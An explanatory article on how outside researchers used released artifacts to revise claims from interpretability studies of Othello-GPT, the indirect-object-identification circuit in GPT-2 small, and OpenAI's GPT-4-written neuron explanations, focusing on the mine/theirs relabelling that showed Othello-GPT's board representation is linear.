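# Reanalyses of released interpretability models and data that revised the original claims

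## The three original studies and what they released

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are thousands or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce a description of what the weights do. Researchers therefore run the network on chosen inputs, record the intermediate numbers, change some of them and observe the effect on the output. From these experiments they draw conclusions such as "the network keeps track of the board" or "these components find the right name".

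Such conclusions depend on many choices, such as which inputs, labels and comparisons to use, and a different choice can give a different answer. Outsiders can check this far more easily if they have the original materials. In 2022 and 2023, three research teams published theirs as artifacts, the field's term for network weights, training data, code or tables of results that others can run or query. One team studied a small network that had learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello, another studied how a language model picks the right name in a sentence, and a team at OpenAI had one language model write explanations for the parts of another. Other researchers then used these artifacts for reanalyses, which are new studies that test an earlier claim on the same network, code or data, or on close copies of them. The reanalyses led to revisions of all three claims.

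### Inside a transformer

All three studies examined transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the Othello study, moves in a game. At every position it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. For the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent language model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Researchers call the gap between the two logits the logit difference. A logit difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so the names are equally probable at a difference of 0, and the right name is about 20 times as probable at a difference of 3.

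At each token position, the network keeps a vector (an ordered list of several hundred numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The network computes the logits from the vector after the last layer. Because that final vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can examine how much any one component added.

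Each layer has two parts. The attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a set of weights over the positions so far, then adds a transformed mix of the vectors at the positions with high weights to the current vector. A head "attends" to the positions it gives high weights. In the example, a head that attends from the final "to" back to "Mary" can bring that name to the position where the network has to produce it. The feed-forward part (MLP) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, hidden units that each take a weighted sum of the residual stream and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds back to the stream. A neuron with a high activation on first names and almost none elsewhere would be a natural candidate for the label "first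 names".

Researchers train probes to find out what information the activations hold. For example, to test whether the vector at the final "to" records which name occurs twice, they run the network on a few thousand such sentences, store each vector with its correct label, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe takes only weighted sums of the activations, so its success means that the property lies along directions in activation space. A nonlinear probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have computed something that the network never did.

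A probe can find information that the network does not use, so researchers also intervene on the network. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and measure how much worse the network does. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In the example, they could also run a version of the sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If copying one head's output from that run into the original run moves the answer towards "John", that head's output carries information about which name repeats.

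### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a network trained only to predict the next token learns anything beyond surface statistics. They chose Othello because its "world" is simple enough to check. Its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

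Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board, including which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, drawn from a pool of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games.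 Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

For each layer, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that predict from the residual stream whether a given square is black, white or empty. The linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation vector, W is a matrix of learned weights and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares. As a second baseline, they trained probes on a network with random weights. These do better than always predicting "empty" because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

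| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% (layer 1) | 25.4% (layer 2) |
| Championship games | 23.6% (layers 4 and 5) | 9.4% (layer 4) |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% (layer 3) | 1.7% (layer 7) |

On the synthetic network, the linear probe beat its random-weight baseline by about six percentage points and the nonlinear probe by about twenty-four. The nonlinear probe's error fell layer by layer, from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7, then rose to 4.6% after the last layer. The decline is consistent with the network building up a representation of the board over successive layers.

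The strongest evidence came from editing. Li and colleagues took a position, chose one square, and changed the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for that square. They did this by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, applied here to the activations x while the probe stayed fixed:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction of the board, B′ is the board with the one square changed, L measures the mismatch between them and α sets the step size. One edit was not enough because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the old board, so the team edited the last position's activations in all five layers from layer 4 onwards. If the network uses this representation, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board.

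The test covered 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to positions no legal game can produce. Errors were illegal moves included in the network's top predictions and legal moves omitted from them. Without an edit, the network's predictions for the old board averaged 2.68 errors against the new board's legal moves in the reachable set and 2.59 in the unreachable set. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for unreachable positions matters most because the network cannot have seen those boards in training, so it cannot be recalling which moves usually follow them.

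Li and colleagues used the same editing method to map which squares matter for a given move. They changed the network's representation of each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. For the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the championship network, other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network trained on games between people trying to win.

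Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT holds a representation of the board, that this representation causally affects its predictions, and that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The editing experiments support the causal claim well. The evidence for nonlinearity was that linear probes failed, but those probes were trained on only one set of labels (black, white and empty).

### The circuit that picks the right name

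In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an existing general-purpose language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The team, mostly at the research organisation Redwood Research, looked for the circuit behind one narrow task that the model does well, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries it out. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), which is completing sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once.

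They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random first names from a list of 100 and everyday places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements a three-step procedure:

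1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they named path patching, a finer form of activation patching. Path patching replaces one head's output with its value on another sentence, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen destination. The other attention heads keep their original outputs. The replacement always came from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so no name repeated and there was no single right answer. If the logit difference fell, the head had been sending something useful along that route.

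In the first pass, with the final logits as the destination, Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend strongly to "Mary" from the last position and copy whatever name they attend to. They then looked for the heads that steer the attention of those three, and repeated this step back to the early layers. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers number heads by layer and position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

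| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token Heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
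| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; as a group, take over when the Name Movers are out |

(An abstract for the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads instead of 26.)

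The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues found that these four heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. They built sentences in which either signal was reversed or scrambled, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and a scrambled name signal counts as 0. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal, which the three-step description leaves out.

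When the team ablated all three Name Movers together, they expected the circuit to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that rewards redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Ablation can therefore make a component look dispensable even though the model normally uses it.

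Measuring how good the circuit is requires switching off everything outside it. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an average level of activation. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each outside head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template and token position. This average keeps what those sentences share, such as grammar and the fact that a name appears at a given position, but discards which name it is and whether it repeats.

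They then defined three criteria in terms of the whole model M, the circuit C, and F(X), the average logit difference when everything outside X is mean-ablated.

- **Faithfulness** asks that F(C) be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 against a full value of 3.56, so the circuit on its own reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** asks that the circuit and the model stay close when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. This catches redundancy. If a model runs two copies of a mechanism side by side, one copy alone is faithful, but removing that copy leaves an empty circuit and a model that still works.
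- **Minimality** asks that every head in the circuit matter. For each head v there should be some set K of other heads such that, with K already gone, removing v as well changes the logit difference noticeably.

There were too many subsets to test completeness on all of them, so the team sampled. When K was a random set or one whole class of heads, the gaps were small. When they built K greedily, adding at each step the head that widened the gap most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those sets had in common. Minimality held in a weak sense, in that each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For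 two of the Backup Name Movers, the change was 0.04.

Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their proposed circuit. But the naive circuit did much worse on completeness when tested with random sets and whole classes of heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits failed about equally badly.

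Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model works by detecting duplicates, repeating the right name where it doesn't change the answer should confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

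The team acknowledges that it did not work out why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, and that it did not explain what the MLPs do. Ablating any single MLP after the first had little effect, but ablating all of them after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, meaning "John" now had the higher logit. The 87% therefore describes 26 heads and every MLP in the network, while the explanation covers only the heads.

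### OpenAI's machine-written neuron explanations

A circuit of 26 heads took a team of researchers a great deal of manual work, and large models have vastly more parts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to automate the work. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, and then had GPT-4 test its own explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a later paper in the same line of research, describes the procedure in outline:

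1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text on which the neuron was active, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description of what sets the neuron off.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives a passage and the explanation, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The better they correlate, the higher the simulation score.

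With sₜ for the simulated activation on token t, aₜ for the real one, and a bar for the average over tokens, the standard formula for a correlation is

ρ = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

It equals 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and is near 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds to "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" in the passages GPT-4 is shown, and GPT-4 explains it as "European capitals". When GPT-4 simulates the neuron from that explanation, it will predict high activations on "Vienna" and low ones on "table". If the neuron responds to every city name, it will also activate strongly on "Chicago", where the simulation predicts a low activation, and the score will drop. But this can only happen if "Chicago" occurs in the text used for scoring, so what a good score means depends on which passages are used.

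OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the "vast majority" of the explanations score poorly, and that over 1,000 neurons (about one in 300) had explanations scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that, in GPT-4's estimate, the explanation captures the bulk of what the neuron does when it is most active, but it found few of these well-explained neurons interesting. *Automated Interpretability*, Bau Lab's class notes on the method, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

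The team also varied parts of the procedure. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, although GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those humans wrote. Scores also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, and when the team trained models with different activation functions. But scores plummeted as the explained model got larger, according to the class notes. This is a problem for a method meant to scale to the largest models, and OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

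OpenAI listed several limits itself:

- A short sentence may be unable to capture a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, and some may track a concept for which people have no word.
- The method relates a neuron's activation to the input text and ignores what the neuron does to the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on full stops might help to capitalise the next word or might keep count of sentences, and the explanation would be the same.
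- The explanations describe a correlation and not a mechanism, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on text unlike the text behind it.
- The procedure uses a lot of computing power.

Bills and colleagues also credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. OpenAI published a large table of scored explanations, which it called imperfect. A small minority looked good, and outsiders had most reason to test those.

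### What an outsider could get hold of

The Othello release was nearly complete. According to the project's instructions, reproduced in *othello gpt probing*, a public copy of the code with additions, Li and colleagues released both sets of games, the weights of the trained networks and the probes, and notebooks for training, probing and editing. The weights let outsiders skip the default training run, which needs eight graphics processors. In February 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, released a version of Othello-GPT for TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a transformer's activations. This made the network much easier to experiment on.

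Wang and colleagues studied a network that was already public, and released the code for their experiments in a modified copy of the same library, then called EasyTransformer. Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer* page describes this as a "one-time code drop" and refers newcomers to TransformerLens, which has a demonstration of several of the paper's experiments. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda recommended the team's overview notebook as a starting point for people who wanted to try this kind of work.

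OpenAI's release was the largest in volume. According to a copy of the project's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it included text samples and activations for every neuron, the explanations with their scores and simulated activations, and tables of the neurons and tokens that connect most strongly to each neuron. In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 small, but it made them by a slightly different method and warned against comparing them directly with the GPT-2 XL set. In August it issued a correction. The published activations were slightly off because OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a faster approximation of GELU, one of their internal functions. For GPT-2 small the median discrepancy was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly either way, but anyone who recomputes the activations from GPT-2's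 weights should expect small mismatches with the published numbers.

| Study | What the team released | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Othello-GPT | Championship and synthetic games, network weights, probe weights, notebooks for training, probing and editing | Train new probes on the identical network, relabel the board, repeat the edits by another method |
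| Wang and colleagues, IOI circuit | Code and notebooks for the experiments; the GPT-2 small weights were already public | Rerun the circuit with other ablations, other sentences or other networks, and examine single heads |
| Bills and colleagues, neuron explanations | Explanations, scores, simulated and real activations for 307,200 neurons, a neuron viewer, and code for explaining and scoring | Pick out the high-scoring explanations, test them on new text, change the neurons and see whether the output follows, score the same explanations in another way |

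## Relabelling the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained their linear probes 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates stayed below 0.1 percentage points, so they could rule out chance as the reason the probes failed. But every run used the same three labels (black, white and empty), so the reruns couldn't reveal that the network tracks the board in another way.

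In March 2023, Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network represents the board linearly. He studied the same network with the weights, games and code that the original team had released. A linear probe recovers almost the whole board if each disc is labelled "mine" or "theirs", according to whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that keeps its colour therefore changes label on the next move, because the turn has passed. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours, in what he called an experiment in doing research fast, and wrote that the project would have been impossible without the release.

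### Why "nonlinear" mattered

Much interpretability work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store each property they compute as a direction in activation space. One reason to expect this is that attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so a property that lies along a direction is directly available to all of them. Linear representations are also easier to study. The stream is a sum of contributions, so any weighted sum of its coordinates splits into one part per component, and researchers can trace a property back to the heads and neurons that wrote it. If Othello-GPT's representation of the board were truly nonlinear, this tracing would not work for it.

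Nanda expected that the network held simpler, linear features and that the nonlinear probe was combining them into a board. He counted the editing experiments as moderate evidence against this, since the network's moves had changed to match the edits that Li's team made through the nonlinear probe. But he was wary of the editing method, because gradient descent can move the activations anywhere that satisfies the probe, including far from any state the network normally reaches.

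### A neuron that swapped colours

He began with activation patching. He took the first 30 moves of one game and made a copy with a different last move, so that the square C0 was a legal next move in the original but not in the copy. (He numbered columns from 0, so C0, D1 and E2 are adjacent on a diagonal.) He then copied the activations of single neurons from the original run into the altered run to see which of them restored the network's score for C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of it. In the reverse test, he corrupted one neuron at a time in the original run and found that no single neuron was necessary. He thought this unsurprising in a network trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy.

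To find out what the neuron responds to, he ran the network on 50 games and examined the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where the neuron was most active. Some had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron tended to be active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. When he swapped the colours on alternate moves before averaging the boards, D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held a disc belonging to the player about to move.

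This combination would be useful because, if C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the mover's, a disc on C0 traps the one on D1, which makes C0 a legal move. The neuron's output raises the score for C0. This description was good enough as a clue, but it isn't complete. When Nanda compared positions with and without the pattern, almost all of the high activations came from positions with it, but many other positions with it gave negative activations. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D1, which can't be a legal move when a disc is already there.

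Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". Instead of following up on more neurons, he trained new probes on the residual stream after layer 6, one on odd moves, when black plays, and one on even moves, when white plays. Both used the ordinary labels of black, white and empty, and both reached near-perfect accuracy. The odd-move probe also worked on even moves if he swapped its answers for black and white, although it was less accurate in the corners. For each square, the two probes had learned nearly opposite directions. Nanda first read the labels as "next player" and "previous player", and credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with the clearer reading of "mine" and "theirs".

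He acknowledged that his setup made the task somewhat easier than the original, because he left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves oddly. He also excluded games in which a player had to pass.

### How a linear board can look nonlinear

A small example shows how the same network can pass one linear test and fail the other. In the example, a square has a disc on it, and the network's activations hold two numbers, m and t. The number m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, while t is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. This gives four cases.

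| Whose disc (m) | Whose turn (t) | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | black (+1) | black |
| mine (+1) | white (−1) | white |
| theirs (−1) | black (+1) | white |
| theirs (−1) | white (−1) | black |

The disc is black when m and t match and white when they differ, so its colour is the product m·t. Equivalently, the disc is black when exactly one of "this disc is mine" and "white is to move" is true, which makes "black" their exclusive-or. Neither m nor t alone gives any information about the colour.

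Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe classifies the disc as black when am + bt + k is greater than zero, for some weights a and b and constant k. The scores in the two black cases are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k. The scores in the two white cases are a − b + k and −a + b + k, which also add up to 2k. To get every case right, the probe would need positive black scores, which make 2k positive, and white scores of zero or less, which make 2k zero or less, so no choice of weights and constant works. The rule "black if m + t − 1 is greater than zero" gets three of the four cases right and is wrong only when the disc is the opponent's and white is to move.

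Normal training wouldn't even find that rule. A probe is trained to minimise an average penalty on its predicted probabilities. When the four cases are equally common, the best linear solution sets a and b to zero and gives black and white a probability of one half each, because any weight on m that improves predictions when black is to move worsens them equally when white is to move. The trained linear probe therefore does no better than chance at predicting the colour of each disc, even though the activations contain all the information needed to determine it.

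Restricting the probe to alternate moves removes the problem. If black is always to move, t is +1 and the colour is m, and if white is always to move, the colour is −m. One weighted sum is enough in each case, and the two sums point in opposite directions, as Nanda's two probes did. Changing the label from black to mine makes one weighted sum enough for all moves together, because the probe then only has to compute m.

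A nonlinear probe can work out the colour itself, and it needs just two hidden units to do it:

colour = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

When m and t match, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is +1, meaning black. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1, meaning white. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this. He considered taking apart one of the released nonlinear probes, which might have settled the question, but didn't because it looked like a lot of work.

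### The full measurement

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the weekend's case studies with systematic tests on the same synthetic-game network. Andrew Lee, of the University of Michigan, ran all the experiments. For each layer, the team trained a linear probe on all moves together to label each square mine, theirs or empty, and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. They included linear and nonlinear probes with the old labels for comparison. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right, with layers numbered from 0 to 7.

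| Layer | Linear: black/white/empty | Nonlinear: black/white/empty | Linear: mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | not given | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the old labels, linear probes are about 75% accurate at every layer. With the new labels, they reach 99.6% at their best layer, compared with 98.7% for the nonlinear probe at its best. They also beat the nonlinear probe at every layer where both have a figure. The nonlinear probe is more flexible, so its lower score makes sense only if it had to use that flexibility to compensate for the poorly chosen old labels.

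The columns appear to be offset by one layer. Before the first layer, the vector at each position encodes only the latest move and its place in the game, and no probe could recover 90.9% of the board from that. The mine/theirs figures must therefore begin after the first layer, whereas the 62.2% in the black/white column looks like a score from before it. Aligning the columns narrows the gap, but the linear probe with the new labels still beats the nonlinear one at every layer, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

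The 75% plateau is also about what the coin-tossing argument predicts. On average about 47% of squares are empty, since the board starts with 60 of its 64 squares empty and each move fills one. (Li and colleagues give the error rate of always answering "empty" as 53% in their main text and 47% in a footnote, and only the first figure fits the game.) A linear probe can tell whether a square is empty, because this depends only on whether the square has appeared in the list of moves. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of every disc would score roughly 47 + 26.5, or 73.5%. (This is unrelated to the three cases out of four in the small example.) Li and colleagues' best score for the same kind of probe was slightly higher, at 79.6%. How impressive these scores are also depends on how well a probe could do from the list of moves alone, without a trained network.

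### Editing the board by adding a vector

In his original post, Nanda had already tested whether the network uses what his probes found. For one square at a time, he reversed the sign of the residual stream's component along the mine/theirs direction after layer 4. On the first position he tried, the network's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board. Other positions needed a larger change or an edit one layer earlier, and flipping two discs together worked less well. Moves that the edit had made legal also tended to get lower scores than moves that were already legal. He called these tests the weakest part of the investigation because he had examined a handful of cases and had no systematic benchmark.

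Nanda and colleagues supplied one by adopting the original team's test, with 1,000 positions and the same count of wrong and missing moves. Their edit is a single addition, repeated at each layer:

x′ = x + α·v

Here x is the residual stream, v is the probe's direction for the desired state of the chosen square (mine, theirs or empty), and α sets how far x moves along v. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's, the intervention adds the "mine" direction for that square.

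| Edit | Average errors when flipping a disc |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Adding the linear probe's vector | 0.10 |

The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is 20 errors over 1,000 positions, and the team describes the two methods as equally effective. They also tested erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which the original experiments had not tried, and it worked about as well.

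The simpler method performs as well as gradient descent, and its success is stronger evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. Gradient descent computes a new adjustment for every position and can exploit any quirk of the probe, so it might steer the network by some route unrelated to the board. The simpler method adds the same vector for a given square and state in every position, changing only its scale. If later layers ignored the "mine" direction, adding it would not produce the right legal moves across 1,000 different games.

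The team found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information earlier layers wrote to the stream may survive an edit at one layer, or that later components may compensate for the edit, as other researchers have seen in language models. Some of the network's attention heads also provide evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on a trained probe. Each attends only to the mover's own past moves or only to the opponent's.

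### Networks trained from scratch

The results above all come from one set of weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own versions of Othello-GPT on more than 20 million simulated games. They cite Nanda's post, so they knew of his idea. They describe the post as lacking an interpretable representation, although it sets out the mine/theirs reading. On a new network with the original design of eight layers and eight heads, linear probes with the old labels scored between 74.9% and 75.8%. With the new labels, scores rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. The new-label scores match those of Nanda and colleagues to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer, which makes it very unlikely that the encoding is an accident of one training run.

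Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But networks from which probes could read the board did not necessarily use it to choose their moves.

To test whether the network used the board, they took a game and chose two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the network on the game with the second move, then replaced the activations at one layer with a vector for the board after the first move. They got that vector by training an approximate inverse of the probe, which turns a board back into activations. If the network was using the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should have moved toward those it gives after the first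 move. Averaged over 50 games, they did so mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In one-layer networks the replacement had no such effect, so a probe could read the board from their activations, but that board did not drive their predictions. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-size one.

The replacement also failed in the last two layers of the full-size network, where the probes were at or near their most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network uses it there. Li and colleagues had seen something similar with their own edits, and reasoned that after an edit in the deepest layers, too little computation remains to change the predictions. In both cases, the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where the network uses the information.

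Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, came to the same view using another retrained network, which was trained on 5 million random games and made legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Baldwin credits Nanda with the insight about labels but accounted more carefully for passes. A player with no legal move has to pass, so the same colour can move twice in a row. Swapping the labels on every other move then makes them wrong, so Baldwin worked out whose turn it was at each position and labelled the discs from that.

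Probes with these labels were most accurate in layer 6, and adding a single vector at layer 4 could flip two discs and bring the predictions close to ideal. Baldwin could even put a disc on an empty square, although in training a square only holds a disc if someone has played there. Some edits had unintended effects. In one position, flipping the disc on A1 should not have changed the legal moves, but the network stopped giving B4 a reasonable probability. The direction for A1 overlapped with the direction for B2, so the edit had flipped that disc too. Baldwin could not tell whether the network entangles the two squares or whether the probe had picked up a correlation between them in the games. A probe can read the board almost perfectly from directions that are slightly wrong, and the error may only become visible when someone edits along them.

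In the most drastic experiment, Baldwin replaced the whole board at once, using an approximate inverse of the probe's matrix to convert a complete board into a vector of 512 numbers. This vector overwrote the residual stream at one position after a chosen layer, erasing anything else stored there. The network's predictions still separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board fairly well. Across about 28,000 substitutions, the results were cleanest at layers 4 and 5. The network mostly rebuilt the true board from the list of moves when the substitution came earlier, and the vector lacked information needed to choose legal moves when it came later.

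The exclusive-or explanation of the original failure also requires a direction that records whose turn it is, and Baldwin found one. A linear probe for whose turn it was had an accuracy above 99%, and its vectors for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly exact opposites. Adding the opposite vector in an early layer switched the network to predicting moves for the other player. In Baldwin's example, the new predictions were almost right but included two illegal moves, and the network rebuilt its mine/theirs board for the new player with some mistakes. So this network, at least, represents and uses both numbers from the small example.

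Accurate probes did not always allow this kind of control. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. Linear probes identified the favoured corner 99% of the time, but adding the vector for a different corner only partly changed the network's preference and also disturbed its board representation. Part of the probes' accuracy came from the board position, since discs pile up near the favoured corner. Probes on a network that had never been trained on such games reached 93%.

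### What became of the original claim

Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the first paper but add to it. This is true of the measurements, since linear probes for black and white do fail, and two teams have now reproduced the failure at about 75% accuracy. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it is also stronger, because it no longer depends on a flexible probe and a flexible editing method. But the relabelling refuted the first paper's inference from the failed probes that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form", and its conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

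Martin Wattenberg of Harvard co-wrote both the original paper and the one that revised its claims. Kenneth Li and David Bau, who also co-wrote the original, commented on Nanda's post before it appeared. Nanda learned only after finishing his experiments that Wattenberg and Olah had already disagreed about the question. As he understood it, Olah had predicted on record that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a truly nonlinear one. A prediction made before the result is better evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than an explanation fitted afterwards. Nanda called the finding moderate evidence for the hypothesis, noting that Othello is much simpler than language and that the network is probably larger than the task requires.

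Wattenberg also contributed an example to the second paper, in which a hypothetical network computes the gravitational force between two objects and one neuron's activation is the square of the distance between them. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, while another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. On this view, a network's representation is linear or nonlinear only with respect to a chosen set of properties.

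The rules of Othello favour the mine/theirs labels before anyone trains a probe, which limits the force of the objection that a researcher who is free to pick the properties can make almost anything come out linear. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour the mover has, so one rule covers both players under mine/theirs labels, while black/white labels need two. The clue neuron and the specialised attention heads also follow the mine/theirs division. For a language model, no rulebook lists the right properties in advance, so a failed linear probe could mean either that the representation is nonlinear or that the researcher tested for the wrong property.

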